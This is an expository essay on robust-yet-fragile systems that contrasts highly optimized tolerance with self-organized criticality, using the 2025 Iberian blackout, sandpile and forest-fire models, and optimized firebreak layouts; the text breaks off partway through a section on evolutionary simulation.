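# Robust-yet-fragile systems and highly optimized tolerance

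## What it means to be robust yet fragile

A system is robust yet fragile when it withstands the disturbances it was designed or evolved to handle but is unusually sensitive to others, including small ones. Engineers and biologists have described this pattern in aircraft, computer networks, cells and immune systems. According to one theory, highly optimized tolerance (HOT), the pattern comes from tuning a system against expected disturbances with limited resources, and the same tuning leads to many small failures and a few enormous ones. In a rival theory, self-organized criticality (SOC), the same distribution of failure sizes arises without tuning.

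The electricity grid is a familiar case. Its operators follow the N-1 rule, which the Norwegian research institute SINTEF explains as the requirement that the grid be able to lose any single line, cable, transformer or generator without any loss of supply. The grid of Spain and Portugal met this standard on the morning of 28 April 2025, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Just after 12:33 that day, both countries lost all their mainland supply, and restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

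*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the official inquiry by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, traces part of the trouble to the successful damping of oscillations in power flows. The agreed procedure that operators used also left the transmission lines more lightly loaded, and lightly loaded lines run at a higher voltage. Generators supplying about 2,000 megawatts disconnected in three steps within twenty seconds. Relays disconnect generators when voltage climbs too high, to protect the equipment, but many of these generators had been helping to hold the voltage down. Each loss therefore pushed the voltage up and tripped more relays in a cascade, a failure that spreads from one part of a system to others. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers when a grid is short of power, started as planned but could not stop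 a collapse caused by excess voltage. ENTSO-E calls the blackout the first of its kind.

Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable requirements, and several conventional power stations were not controlling voltage as they should. Even so, the grid was robust to the loss of any one component but fragile to a fast rise in voltage.

### Robust to what?

That last sentence would mean little if it didn't name a system and two different disturbances. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, include these details in their definition. They call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances, and fragile if it does not, so a claim of fragility needs the same details as a claim of robustness.

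In *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks*, Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define robustness as a property's being insensitive to a disturbance, rather than staying the same, since almost any property shifts a little when a system is disturbed. They give "Are bacteria robust?" as an example of a badly posed question. To answer it, one must know which species in which surroundings, which property (growth, say, or movement), which changes (temperature, pressure, nutrients) and how to measure the effect. Leaving these unspecified has caused confusion. Dunne and colleagues found that food webs with denser links are more robust to the loss of species, while Vieira and Almeida-Neto found the reverse for networks of species that benefit one another. Schwarze and colleagues point out that such results need not conflict, because they concern different kinds of robustness.

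How robust a system appears can depend on how the effect of a failure is measured. In an invented example, one power grid fails to deliver 1 per cent of demand for an hour every week, while another runs perfectly for twenty years and then goes completely dark for about ten hours. Over the twenty years they lose roughly the same amount of energy, so they are about equally robust by average loss, but the second is far less robust by worst loss. An engineer who minimizes average loss has no reason to prefer the first.

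Fragility also has a narrower sense, which is more useful here. Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, reserve the word for large, harmful changes that may result from small but specific variations in a system's surroundings or parts. A bridge is fragile in this sense if it collapses because one bolt is a millimetre too short, but not if it collapses under a direct missile hit.

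Every system fails under some conditions, so "robust yet fragile" means little unless the robustness helps to produce the fragility. Alderson and Doyle (2007) write in *Can Complexity Science Support the Engineering of Critical Network Infrastructures?* that designing for one kind of robustness often leads directly to a different kind of fragility. An efficient system copes well with scarce resources because it keeps little in reserve, and so it may stop when a single component breaks. Jean Carlson and Doyle, who originated highly optimized tolerance, go further in *Complexity and robustness* (2002), where they describe robust-yet-fragile behaviour as inevitable rather than an accident of evolution or design. That is much harder to establish than the existence of systems that are strong in one respect and weak in another, because a weakness may be something nobody fixed rather than a result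 of protection elsewhere.

### Heavy tails and power laws

The other half of the subject concerns how large failures are. Suppose a district records 1,000 fires, with these invented sizes:

| Size of fire (hectares) | Number of fires | Total area burnt (hectares) | Fires at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 100 |
| 100 | 9 | 900 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

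The typical fire burns one hectare, but the ten largest fires, 1 per cent of the total, burn 1,900 of the 3,700 hectares, and the single largest burns more than a quarter. An inspector who examined 100 of these fires at random would have about one chance in three of seeing none of the ten largest, so a long run of small losses can be poor evidence of safety.

Sizes like these have a heavy tail, which usually means that very large values are more likely than they would be under an exponential distribution (Marković and Gros, 2013, *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*). In the table, a fire has a one in a hundred chance of reaching 100 hectares. If fire sizes followed an exponential distribution with the same average, 3.7 hectares, that chance would be about two in a trillion.

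The last column of the table shows the simplest kind of heavy tail, a power law. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the number of fires at least that large by ten. In general, under a power law the share of events of size *l* or more falls as

*l*<sup>−α</sup>

where the exponent α says how fast large events thin out. In the table α is 1. A smaller α means more large events. With α = 2 the largest hundredth of the fires would do only about a tenth of the damage, while with α = ½ the single largest fire in a thousand would do about three-quarters of it. When α is 1 or less, the average size has no finite value at all unless something, such as the extent of the forest, caps the largest event. (Many authors, Marković and Gros among them, quote the exponent for the probability of a given size instead of the cumulative share, and their figure is larger by one.)

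Researchers usually look for a power law on a cumulative plot. The horizontal axis shows event size and the vertical axis shows the share of events at least that large. Both axes are logarithmic, so a power law appears as a straight line with slope −α. Other distributions, such as the log-normal, can also look straight over a limited range, and distinguishing them from a power law requires data that span several orders of magnitude. Marković and Gros report that Clauset and colleagues re-analyzed data sets in which simple line-fitting had indicated power laws. Some followed exponential or log-normal distributions instead. For others, a power law remained a reasonable description, but the data could not rule out the alternatives.

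### Random grids and the critical density

Both theories use the same toy world, a square grid in which each site either holds a tree or stands empty. Trees that touch along a side belong to one connected cluster. A spark that lands on a tree burns its whole cluster, and a spark that lands on an empty site burns nothing. Here T marks a tree, a dot an empty site, and x an empty site of special interest:

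```
T T . . T
. T . . T
. T x T T
T . . T .
T . T . .
```

There are twelve trees, and the largest cluster, on the right, has five. Adding one more tree at x joins the four trees at upper left to the five on the right, making a cluster of ten that reaches from one side of the grid to the other. If sparks land anywhere with equal chance, the average fire grows from 1.8 trees to 4.2. The forest has one more tree, but the average number left standing after a spark drops from about 10.2 to 8.8.

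On a grid this small, the position of x is a matter of chance. On a very large grid with randomly placed trees, these chance effects average out, and the change comes at a definite share of occupied sites, the critical density, where one connected cluster first spans the whole grid. Well below this density, all clusters are small and fires die out quickly. Well above it, nearly every tree belongs to one giant cluster, and a single spark can burn most of the forest. At the critical density, clusters come in every size, so fires do too, and their sizes follow a power law.

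Self-organized criticality (SOC) and highly optimized tolerance (HOT) explain power laws differently. In SOC, a system reaches its critical point by itself, as when a model sandpile grows grain by grain until it slides. In the forest model in Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a designer chooses where the trees go. Lines of empty sites act as firebreaks, so the forest can be far denser than a random one could safely be, and a power law appears at a range of densities without a critical point. Carlson and Doyle list four features of HOT systems: high performance under expected disturbances, extreme sensitivity to flaws and surprises, a specialized structure, and power laws, which they call the least consequential of the four. Because both theories produce power laws, a straight line on a log-log cumulative plot cannot show which theory is right.

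### Three routes from protection to disaster

It also cannot show how protection was related to the large events. At least three explanations connect the two, and discussions of robust-yet-fragile systems often shift between them without distinguishing them.

Stored-up load is the most familiar source of fragility. When a fire service puts out every small fire, the dead wood those fires would have cleared piles up, and eventually a fire starts that nobody can put out. The sandpile model includes the buildup, since stress at each site grows in small steps until it passes a threshold and spills over to the neighbours. But it doesn't include anyone preventing the small slides, so that part of the explanation is an extra assumption that the model alone doesn't support.

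A system can be fragile where its protection is thin, even if no hazard has built up there. A town might build its only fire station beside the mill, where nine in ten fires begin. Crews would reach the mill in five minutes but take forty to reach the warehouses across the river. A warehouse that caught fire would therefore burn to the ground, even though nothing had been piling up there and the crew did its job. The same mechanism operates in the HOT forest, where the best design puts most of the firebreaks where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken stands of trees where sparks are rare.

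A system can also fail through the part meant to protect it. Alderson and Doyle regard automated control systems as the main source of robust-yet-fragile behaviour, because the equipment that steadies a system in normal use can do extreme harm if it fails or someone hijacks it. Csete and Doyle give the example of a toy robot with a controller that steers it away from obstacles. A small software bug could make the robot seek collisions, which a simpler toy with no controller could never do. Their biological example is autoimmune disease, in which the cells that defend the body attack it. Alderson and Doyle also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, lost on its first flight after the same software fault crashed the backup flight computer and then the main one. This example is weaker because the backup failed to help but did not cause the loss.

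The right response depends on which of the three explanations applies. If load is building up, the length of the quiet period matters, and letting some small events run their course should make the next large one smaller. If protection is thin, quiet years change nothing, and small fires at the mill don't protect the warehouses. More protection or a different division of it would help, and the main danger is a change in where the sparks fall. If the safeguard itself is the danger, removing it would prevent that disaster but bring back the everyday failures it was there to stop, so the sensible remedy is usually to test it harder or limit what it can do.

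The Iberian blackout fits this last pattern best, because relays meant to protect individual generators drove the collapse. Thin protection also played a part, since the emergency plans could not handle a fast rise in voltage. ENTSO-E attributes the blackout to events that day and to standing rules and settings, which gives no reason to think that risk had built up during years without a blackout.

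### Where the two theories came from

Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced self-organized criticality (SOC) in 1987, and it became a leading candidate for a single explanation of power laws in earthquakes, solar flares and other phenomena. Carlson, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Doyle, at the California Institute of Technology, released their preprint on highly optimized tolerance (HOT) in December 1998 as an explicit alternative. Carlson and Doyle (1999), in *Highly optimized tolerance*, applied the idea to forest grids and sandpiles, and a short letter with the same main title, *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000), followed in March 2000. Doyle came to the problem from control engineering, the study of how to keep aircraft, power stations and other machines steady by feedback. His first journal paper, listed in Caltech's *J. Doyle's Bio*, was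 "Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators" (1978), whose full abstract is "There are none." An LQG regulator is a controller that performs best on average when its model of the machine is exact and the disturbances are random noise of a known kind, but no amount of error in that model, however small, is guaranteed to leave the machine under control.

Developers now harden AI systems, through training or added safeguards, against the failures they see most often. Does this leave the systems more exposed to rare and severe failures, and if so, by which of the three routes?

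## Simple models in which disasters need no design: self-organized criticality

A random grid is critical only if its density is set to exactly the right value. Self-organized criticality (SOC) is the proposal that some systems move to a critical state by themselves and stay there. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987) offered it in *Self-Organized Criticality* as an explanation of 1/f noise, fluctuations that are strongest at low frequencies and appear in signals as different as starlight and the flow of the Nile. Physicists have mostly dropped that application, but the paper's sandpile model is still the standard example of large failures that happen without design or an unusual shock.

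### The sandpile

The model is a square grid on which each square holds a whole number of grains. It runs as follows:

1. Drop one grain on a square chosen at random.
2. Any square that now holds four or more grains topples: it loses four, and each of its four neighbours gains one. At the edge, where a neighbour is missing, that grain leaves the grid.
3. Repeat step 2 until every square holds three grains or fewer.
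4. Only then drop the next grain.

"Grain" is a loose word here, because the number on a square is the steepness of the pile at that point, not its height. In the 1987 letter, the pile starts too steep everywhere and collapses, and then one square is nudged at a time. The version that builds up from nothing comes from a longer paper, Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988), *Self-organized criticality*.

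Here is one avalanche on a grid of nine squares:

```
start    grain on   centre     two edge    corner
         centre     topples    squares     topples
                               topple
1 3 2    1 3 2      1 4 2      2 0 4       2 1 0
2 3 3    2 4 3      3 0 4      3 2 0       3 2 1
0 2 1    0 2 1      0 3 1      0 3 2       0 3 2
```

One grain caused four topplings and sent four grains off the grid. If it had landed on any of the six squares that held fewer than three grains, no square would have toppled. Only two squares in the last grid hold three grains, and a new grain on either would topple that square alone, so the next grain cannot start another slide as large.

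The same feedback works on large grids. Grains arrive anywhere but leave only at the edge. When the pile holds few grains, slides stop after a few squares, almost nothing reaches the edge, and the pile fills up. When it holds many, slides run far and carry grains off the edge. Without anyone choosing the level, the pile settles where one grain leaves, on average, for each grain that arrives.

This balance also forces some slides to be large. A toppling moves grains by a single square, in no preferred direction, and a grain that wanders like this needs on the order of *L*² moves to leave a grid *L* squares wide. The average slide therefore has to grow as *L*², so doubling the grid's width makes the average slide about four times as large. This rules out a fixed typical size, though it doesn't prove that slide sizes follow a power law.

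The wait in step 4 also matters because, as Bak and colleagues point out, if grains landed during a slide, slides would overlap and the pile would build up past its critical slope. The scaling would then hold over a shorter range.

Only some of the squares in a critical pile are about to topple. *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, a 2015 retrospective by Watkins, Pruessner and other physicists who work on the theory, gives the average on a large grid as 17/8, or 2.125, grains per square. If every square held three grains, one more grain would set off a slide across the whole grid, and the depleted squares it left behind would block later slides. The pile settles between the fully loaded and depleted states, with enough loaded squares for a slide to cross the grid and enough depleted ones to stop most slides before they do.

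In the 1987 simulations, on a 50-by-50 grid, slides of exactly 100 topplings were about a tenth as common as slides of exactly 10, and the pattern held over roughly two orders of magnitude. The 1988 paper added stronger evidence that the pile reaches this state by itself. Bak and colleagues grew a pile grain by grain, dropped another 100,000 grains on it once it had settled, and got a distribution they could not distinguish from that of the collapsed pile. When they cut a random tenth of the links between neighbouring squares, the pile grew steeper until slides of all sizes occurred again, with no detectable change in the exponent.

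### The forest fire model

Barbara Drossel and Franz Schwabl published their forest fire model in 1992. *Scaling laws and simulation results for the self-organized critical forest-fire model* (Clar, Drossel and Schwabl, 1994) gives its rules. At each step, an empty site grows a tree with probability *p*, and lightning ignites a tree with a much smaller probability *f*. Fire spreads from each burning tree to its neighbours until the whole cluster has burned, leaving its sites empty.

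If fires burn out much faster than trees grow, a simulation can treat them as instantaneous. Then only the ratio *p*/*f* matters, which is the number of sites that get a chance to grow a tree between lightning strikes. The program picks a site at random and, if it has a tree, burns that tree's cluster. It then picks *p*/*f* sites at random, plants a tree on each empty one, and repeats.

In the five-by-five forest described earlier, when lightning is frequent compared with growth, a strike will probably burn one of the two clusters beside the site marked x before x fills. When lightning is rare, x fills first and the next strike can burn all ten trees.

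The average fire size follows from simple bookkeeping. Call the share of sites with trees ρ. Of the *p*/*f* planting attempts between strikes, a share 1 − ρ land on empty ground and produce a tree. In the long run the fires must burn as many trees as grow, and only a share ρ of strikes hit a tree at all. The average fire therefore burns

(*p*/*f*) × (1 − ρ)/ρ

trees. With *p*/*f* at 1,000, Pruessner and Jensen (2002), in *Broken scaling in the Forest Fire Model*, measured a density of 0.398 and an average fire of about 1,511 trees, against 1,515 from the formula. With *p*/*f* at 32,000 the density had barely moved, to 0.407, but the average fire had grown to about 46,700 trees. Rarer lightning hardly reduces the number of trees that burn in the long run, because in this model fire is the only way a tree can die. It packs the burning into fewer and larger fires.

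The feedback resembles the sandpile's. In a sparse forest, fires are small and trees grow faster than they burn, while in a dense one a single lightning strike clears a large area. Trees disappear wherever they burn, so the model needs no edge like the sandpile's. It requires three widely separated time scales, with burning much faster than growth and growth much faster than lightning. If trees grew too quickly, new ones would appear beside a large fire while it was still burning, and the fire might never go out.

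### What the models imply about disasters

In both models, a large event starts exactly as a small one does. The biggest slide in the record began with one grain, no different from the thousands that moved nothing, and became large because of how the rest of the pile was arranged. *A Self-Organized Criticality Model of Extreme Events and Cascading Disasters*, a 2025 paper on air traffic networks, draws the usual practical conclusion that catastrophic failures are often structural features of a system under constant stress, and that managers should attend to the stress as well as to individual failures.

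Large events are hard to predict for the same reason. Watkins and colleagues quote Per Bak's argument, from a 1999 debate on earthquakes, that the crust is in essentially the same state before a large earthquake as before a small one. The theory still allows statements about probability, but these can conflict. Bak held that earthquakes in SOC models cluster, so the longer a region has been quiet, the longer the expected wait for the next large one. Watkins and colleagues note that where a slow supply builds up and escapes in bursts, as in the nine-square example, the system cannot sustain large events in quick succession. On this second argument, a long quiet spell makes a large event more likely. The stored-up load explanation of disasters requires the risk to rise in this way, which SOC alone does not guarantee.

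The models also have no layout fitted to where trouble usually starts. Lightning in a Drossel-Schwabl forest is equally likely to strike anywhere, so the eastern and western halves have the same mixture of sparse and dense patches. If lightning suddenly began to strike only the eastern half, the next fire would have the same distribution of sizes as before. The west, now free of fires, would grow thick with trees only later. The same change could be disastrous at once in a forest with firebreaks designed around the usual sparks. This is one of the clearest differences between SOC and highly optimized tolerance (HOT).

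### Does the forest fire model have a power law?

Early simulations of the forest fire model gave nearly straight lines on logarithmic plots, and much of the work of the 1990s went into measuring their slopes. Grassberger (2002), in *Critical Behaviour of the Drossel-Schwabl Forest Fire Model*, ran the model on grids of up to 65,536 by 65,536 sites, with *p*/*f* as high as 256,000, and the lines no longer looked straight. Over the middle range, fire sizes followed a power law with a cumulative exponent α of about 0.19, but the plots had a bump of extra fires near the largest sizes. The bump rose higher above the line as *p*/*f* increased, whereas its height would have stayed the same if a single power law with a cutoff described all the fires. A line along the tops of the bumps gave an α of about 0.11.

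The density of trees also exceeded earlier extrapolations, which had put it at about 0.408 for extremely rare lightning. Grassberger measured 0.411, still rising, and conjectured that it eventually reaches 0.593, the critical density of a random grid. By his own very crude estimate, this would take a *p*/*f* of about 10<sup>40</sup>, which no computer simulation or real forest could reach.

The average density also obscures how uneven the model forest is. Most of it consists of patches that are either far too sparse for fire to spread or far denser than the critical density. A dense patch remains until lightning happens to strike it, whereas an overloaded square in a sandpile topples at once, so a sandpile can't store up load in the same way. Of the two classic SOC models, the forest fire model therefore fits the stored-up load explanation better, but the case that it is critical is weaker.

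Pruessner and Jensen independently reached a similar conclusion, using grids of up to 32,000 by 32,000. If the model followed a true power law with a moving cutoff, the curves for different values of *p*/*f* could be laid on top of one another. But when they lined up the peaks, the dips no longer matched. *Self-organization without conservation* (2009) reviews this work and concludes that the model shows apparent scaling over a few orders of magnitude but is not critical.

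In *The Forest Fire Model Revisited*, Palmieri and Jensen (2017) later offered a partial defence. They accept that the model has no exact power law, but find that it fluctuates near a critical point, much as the atmosphere does with rain. Water vapour builds up past the level at which heavy rain sets in, and showers bring it back down. They suggest that this may make the model more relevant to real systems, which have no reason to sit exactly at a critical point. That seems fair, but it weakens the theory, because many other mechanisms also produce a rough power law over a limited range.

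The original sandpile has similar trouble. Marković and Gros show that the exponents that fit its large avalanches do not fit its small ones, and Watkins and colleagues concede that nobody has fully determined its scaling after decades of simulation. Experiments on real sand found no robust power law either, though experiments on rice piles did better. The best evidence comes from two less famous computer models: the Manna model, a sandpile that passes its grains to neighbours at random, and the Oslo model, which simulates a rice pile. In the Manna model, the power law stays the same when researchers change details such as the shape of the grid, and the pile reaches by itself a critical point that researchers can also find by tuning it by hand. Self-organized criticality therefore does occur, at least in computer models, even if its two best-known examples are poor ones.

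### What counts as self-organized criticality

Some of the controversy arises because people defend different claims under the name SOC. The narrowest claim is that some natural systems tune themselves to a critical point. Watkins and colleagues describe how readers, with some encouragement from Bak's popular writing, extended this to all fractals (shapes that look alike at every scale), then to all power laws, and finally to the unpredictability of history. They consider the claims about all fractals and all power laws long refuted. Power laws also occur where nothing resembles an avalanche, as in the sizes of fragments from smashed frozen potatoes.

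Their definition requires more than a heavy tail. Event sizes in a SOC system must follow a power law up to a limit set only by the system's size. Activity at distant places and times must be correlated, and the correlation must fall off as a power law. The system must also reach this state without outside adjustment. Researchers usually measure only event sizes because correlations are much harder to measure, but some sandpile models have power-law avalanches and no spatial correlation.

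Watkins and colleagues also propose that SOC arises when parts interact through thresholds, activity comes in separate bursts, and the supply is much slower than the bursts. The forest fire model appears to meet these conditions but still fails to scale properly. They take this as a sign that the list may be missing a condition, which nobody has yet identified.

Critics have also asked whether the tuning has really gone away. Someone has to hold back the next grain until the last slide has finished, a role some physicists called a "babysitter" or a "farmer". Clar and colleagues defend their own model by arguing that very different time scales are common in nature, whereas a temperature or density that happens to sit at one exact value is a coincidence. This is persuasive for earthquakes, where strain builds up over centuries and is released in seconds, but less so for a system under a heavy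 and uneven load, where a second disturbance may well arrive before the first is over.

Solar flares show how hard it is to test the theory of self-organized criticality (SOC) against real data. Their energies follow a power law over more than eight orders of magnitude, a far wider range than in most natural records. A sandpile-like model of flares from 1991 reproduces this and also predicts that the waiting times between flares should look random. One team found no link between the size of a flare and the time since the previous one, and took that as support for the model. Another found that the waiting times themselves followed a power law, which contradicts it. Watkins and colleagues add that random waiting times are not typical of SOC, so neither result is strong evidence for or against SOC in flares. They conclude that SOC may be at work in earthquakes, solar flares and rainfall, that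 it is almost certainly not everywhere, and that no complete theory of it exists.

The idea has kept spreading since then. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) counts more than 10,000 publications that cite the 1987 letter, up from about 6,600 in the 2015 retrospective. The stated standards of proof have also tightened. *New Trends in Astrophysical Self-Organized Criticality* (2025), which reviews a decade of modelling, repeats the warning that avalanches and power laws are not sufficient evidence of SOC. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) distinguishes criticality, which is a state, from self-organization, which is how a system reaches that state and stays there. It proposes looking directly for the system's tendency to return to the critical state. For a forest or a power grid, that would mean not only counting failures but also measuring the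 load over time to see whether it falls after being high and rises after being low.

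## Simple models in which design shapes the disasters: the optimized forest

Carlson and Doyle proposed a forest model in which a designer who knows where sparks tend to fall lays out the whole grid in advance. It is an alternative to the forest fire model and the sandpile, where nobody chooses the positions of the trees or grains. The designer plants once, one spark lands, and the calculation ends. Trees don't grow back and dead wood doesn't build up, so a disaster in this model must have some cause other than accumulated load.

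### The rules

The grid and the way fire spreads are the same as before. One spark lands on the site in row *i* and column *j* with probability *P*(*i*, *j*), and the designer knows these probabilities, for instance from records of past fires. The designer places the trees so as to make the yield as high as possible. The yield *Y* is the density of trees, ρ, minus the expected burn, both counted as shares of the whole grid:

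*Y* = ρ − (average share of the grid that burns)

The distribution of fire sizes depends heavily on how much the designer knows about where sparks will land. A designer who knew the exact site could leave it empty and prevent any fire. If sparks were equally likely everywhere, the best layout on a large grid would be a set of equal cells, and the fires would all be about the same size. The heavy tail appears between these extremes, when sparks are more likely in some places than others but possible everywhere.

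### Random planting

Suppose first that the designer can choose only the density and must then scatter the trees at random. On a very large grid, the yield is

*Y* = ρ − *P*<sub>∞</sub><sup>2</sup>

where *P*<sub>∞</sub> is the chance that a given site belongs to the giant cluster. It enters twice because the spark must land on the giant cluster, which happens with probability *P*<sub>∞</sub>, and the fire then burns a share *P*<sub>∞</sub> of the grid. Below the critical density there is no giant cluster, so the yield equals the density. At a density of 0.9 nearly every tree belongs to the giant cluster, and the yield is only about 0.9 − 0.81, or 0.09.

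The best density for random planting is therefore the critical one, 0.593. A planter who knew nothing about firebreaks and tried one density after another would end up at the critical point and see fires of all sizes. Carlson and Doyle suggest that primitive systems might reach criticality in this way, through crude optimization instead of the feedback in self-organized criticality (SOC).

### Two ways to design a forest

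The designer can do much better with control over individual sites. Carlson and Doyle tried two methods on a grid of 32 by 32 sites. Most sparks fell near the upper left corner, and their frequency decreased away from it like the tail of a bell curve. By their formula, a spark is about 10<sup>20</sup> times as likely on the corner site as on the site diagonally opposite. They chose this thin-tailed distribution to show that a heavy tail in fire sizes does not require one in the sparks.

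The first method starts with a full forest and clears straight firebreaks along its length and width, leaving rectangular blocks of trees. A computer can find the best arrangement of this kind by searching through the possible numbers and positions of firebreaks.

The second method starts with an empty grid and adds trees one at a time, each on the site that gives the highest expected yield. It never looks ahead or moves a tree, and it compares at most 1,024 empty sites at each step. Even so, the yield rises above 0.9. Passing the critical density has no visible effect. The yield peaks at a much higher density, then falls as the last gaps fill. At the peak, the forest consists of dense, compact cells surrounded by lines of empty sites. On larger grids, the peak yield approaches 1 because firebreaks one site wide take up a smaller share of the land.

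Both methods produced fire sizes with a power-law tail. The tree-by-tree forest also had this tail at a density below the peak. At that density, many trees near the upper left corner stood in a checkerboard pattern, touching only at their corners, so a spark there burned a single tree. In a random forest, the power law appears only at the critical density.

Fire sizes on a grid of 1,024 sites can span only about three orders of magnitude, which is a short range for identifying a power law. Carlson and Doyle report that the pattern continues on larger grids, based on simulations and, in some cases, calculations. They also found power-law tails with straight firebreaks when the spark frequencies followed an exponential distribution or a Cauchy distribution, which is itself heavy-tailed.

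### Why firebreaks gather where sparks are common

A smaller example shows how the optimization works. The forest is a strip one site wide and 101 sites long, and only one site can be cleared as a firebreak. Nine-tenths of the sparks fall evenly on the first ten sites, and the rest fall evenly on the other 91.

If the firebreak is in the middle, nearly every spark burns 50 trees. The best place for it is site 10. Then 81 per cent of sparks burn the nine trees on the left, 9 per cent land on the bare ground of the firebreak, and 10 per cent burn the 91 trees on the right. The average fire burns about 16 trees. If the firebreak were one site further left, the 9 per cent of sparks that land on site 10 would burn the large stand, and the average would rise to 23.

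| | Firebreak at site 10 | Firebreak in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Average fire, sparks as expected | 16 trees | 50 trees |
| Largest possible fire | 91 trees | 50 trees |
| Average fire, sparks equally likely everywhere | 83 trees | 50 trees |
| Average fire, one tree planted in the firebreak | 101 trees | 101 trees |

The designer has cut the average loss by two-thirds but nearly doubled the worst loss. This trade-off makes sense because a large stand of trees adds little to the average loss if sparks seldom reach it, whereas another firebreak there would take up land that could hold trees.

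On the full grid, the designer makes the same choice many times. The best layout has small cells that burn often near the upper left corner, and larger cells further away, where sparks are rarer. The frequency of fires of a given size is the total chance of a spark in all the cells of that size, and in the optimized layout this total falls as the size increases. The layout has very large cells only where sparks almost never land, but a fire in one of them destroys a large part of the forest. The exponent can be calculated in a simpler model of the same trade-off.

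Design can produce the heavy tail without making fires worse overall. In Carlson and Doyle's comparison, the random forest at the critical density had the largest average fire, even though it had the fewest trees.

### Two ways to break the design

The last two rows of the small table show the two forms of fragility. The first appears when the distribution of sparks changes. If sparks become equally likely everywhere, the strip with the optimized firebreak loses five times as many trees as before, and does much worse than the untuned strip. Carlson and Doyle found a more striking reversal on the full grid when they took a forest optimized for a Gaussian distribution of sparks and let the sparks fall evenly. The frequency of fires then rose in proportion to their size, so fires of 100 trees were ten times as common as fires of 10. A random spark is more likely to land in a large cell than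 in a small one, and the designer had left large cells unbroken on the assumption that sparks would almost never reach them. In a random forest, changing where the sparks fall makes no difference on average.

The second form is a flaw in the layout. A single tree in a firebreak lets a fire spread to the next cell. This does the most harm where a small cell that burns often borders a much larger one, because common sparks then cause fires of a size that should be rare. In the strip, one misplaced tree raises the average fire size sixfold, from 16 trees to 101. With the firebreak in the middle, the same mistake only doubles it. One extra tree hardly ever matters in a large random forest, though it did in the earlier five-by-five example.

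In both cases the spark is no stronger than usual. When the sparks move, the disaster comes from thin protection, because the designer left some areas with few firebreaks. The leaking firebreak is harder to place among the three routes to disaster. It fails, but unlike the relays in the Iberian blackout, it doesn't start or spread trouble that would have been harmless without it. The danger comes from the trees around it, which are so dense that growing them without firebreaks would have been reckless.

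A designer can protect against misplaced trees or several sparks at once, but this lowers the yield somewhat. Carlson and Doyle compare this to the common engineering practice of running a system somewhat below its peak performance, like the less dense forest with its checkerboards. A designer can also optimize for something other than average yield, and accept a lower yield in return for smaller worst fires.

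### Four features, and a comparison with self-organized criticality

The forest has all four features that Carlson and Doyle attribute to systems in a state of highly optimized tolerance (HOT). Its yield exceeds 0.9 under the expected sparks, but a tree in a firebreak or a change in where sparks fall can undo that advantage. Its compact cells and orderly barriers would almost never arise by chance, and its losses follow a power law. Carlson and Doyle rank the power law last because a critical forest has one too, whereas the other three features distinguish an optimized forest from a critical one. *Complexity and robustness* also describes specialized structure and robust-yet-fragile behaviour as the most important features of complex systems, and says that each reinforces the other. This ranking makes the theory harder to test, because lists of event sizes are easy to find, but evidence about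 structure and sensitivity requires detailed knowledge of how a system works.

The table compares the two kinds of forest. It also draws on *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002), which replaces the designer with evolution.

| | SOC (random forest at the critical density) | HOT (optimized forest) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the power law | Connected clusters of every size at the critical point | Trade-off between the size of a cell and the chance of a spark in it |
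| Where the power law appears | At one density | Over a range of higher densities |
| Yield | About 0.59 at best | Above 0.9 on a 32 × 32 grid |
| Layout | Random, with ragged, fractal clusters | Compact cells with firebreaks between them |
| Exponent α | Small, so the tail is very flat | Larger, so the tail is steeper |
| Share of the forest lost in the largest fires | Shrinks towards zero on ever larger grids | Can remain large |
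| Sparks begin to fall elsewhere | No change in fire sizes | Large fires can become common |
| One tree added | Almost no effect | Can join two cells |

The middle column describes a random forest that someone has set to the critical density, which Carlson and Doyle use to represent SOC. The Drossel-Schwabl forest instead arranges itself into sparse and overgrown patches. If lightning struck one side of it more often for a long time, trees would also grow thicker on the other side, without a designer. A system that is dense where trouble is rare was therefore not necessarily optimized by anyone, though the optimized forest is still distinctive in its high yield and deliberate barriers.

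Carlson and Doyle suggest a test for real systems that doesn't depend on power laws. If rearranging a few parts, changing the boundary conditions, or replacing specialized parts with random ones radically changes a system's behaviour, the system is probably in a HOT state. Their laboratory example is water in a pipe. In a straight, smooth pipe, the flow can stay orderly up to a Reynolds number (a measure of a flow's tendency towards turbulence) of about 100,000. In a rough or twisting pipe, it becomes turbulent below 1,000. The smooth pipe therefore carries far more water at the same pressure, but a little roughness or vibration can remove this advantage. Experimenters can roughen a pipe to test it, but they can seldom make similar changes to a power grid or an economy.

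### How far the forest can be trusted

The model shows that optimization against uneven hazards can by itself produce both the fragility and the heavy tail. Carlson and Doyle stress that they did not intend it to represent any particular system realistically, and that it has little to do with how foresters manage real woodland.

The model makes the demanding assumption that a single designer controls every site, knows the exact spark probabilities and cares only about the average. The conclusion doesn't depend on perfect optimization, as the simple tree-by-tree method shows. In their 2000 letter, Carlson and Doyle also found that even small amounts of design lead to HOT states. The conclusion doesn't require a single designer either. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided the forest among players who each pursue their own interest. The forest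 remained robust and its landscape uneven as the number of players grew.

### Evolution in place of a designer

Zhou and colleagues asked whether random mutation and natural selection would produce the same structures. Each organism is a forest of 16 by 16 sites, and its pattern of trees and gaps serves as its genes. Sparks again fall mostly near the upper left corner. The simulation starts with 1,000 random forests, and in each generation every forest leaves two offspring. On average, one of the two has a mutation, which adds or removes a tree at one site. The program discards any forest with a yield below 0.4, then removes the least fit of the rest until 1,000 remain.

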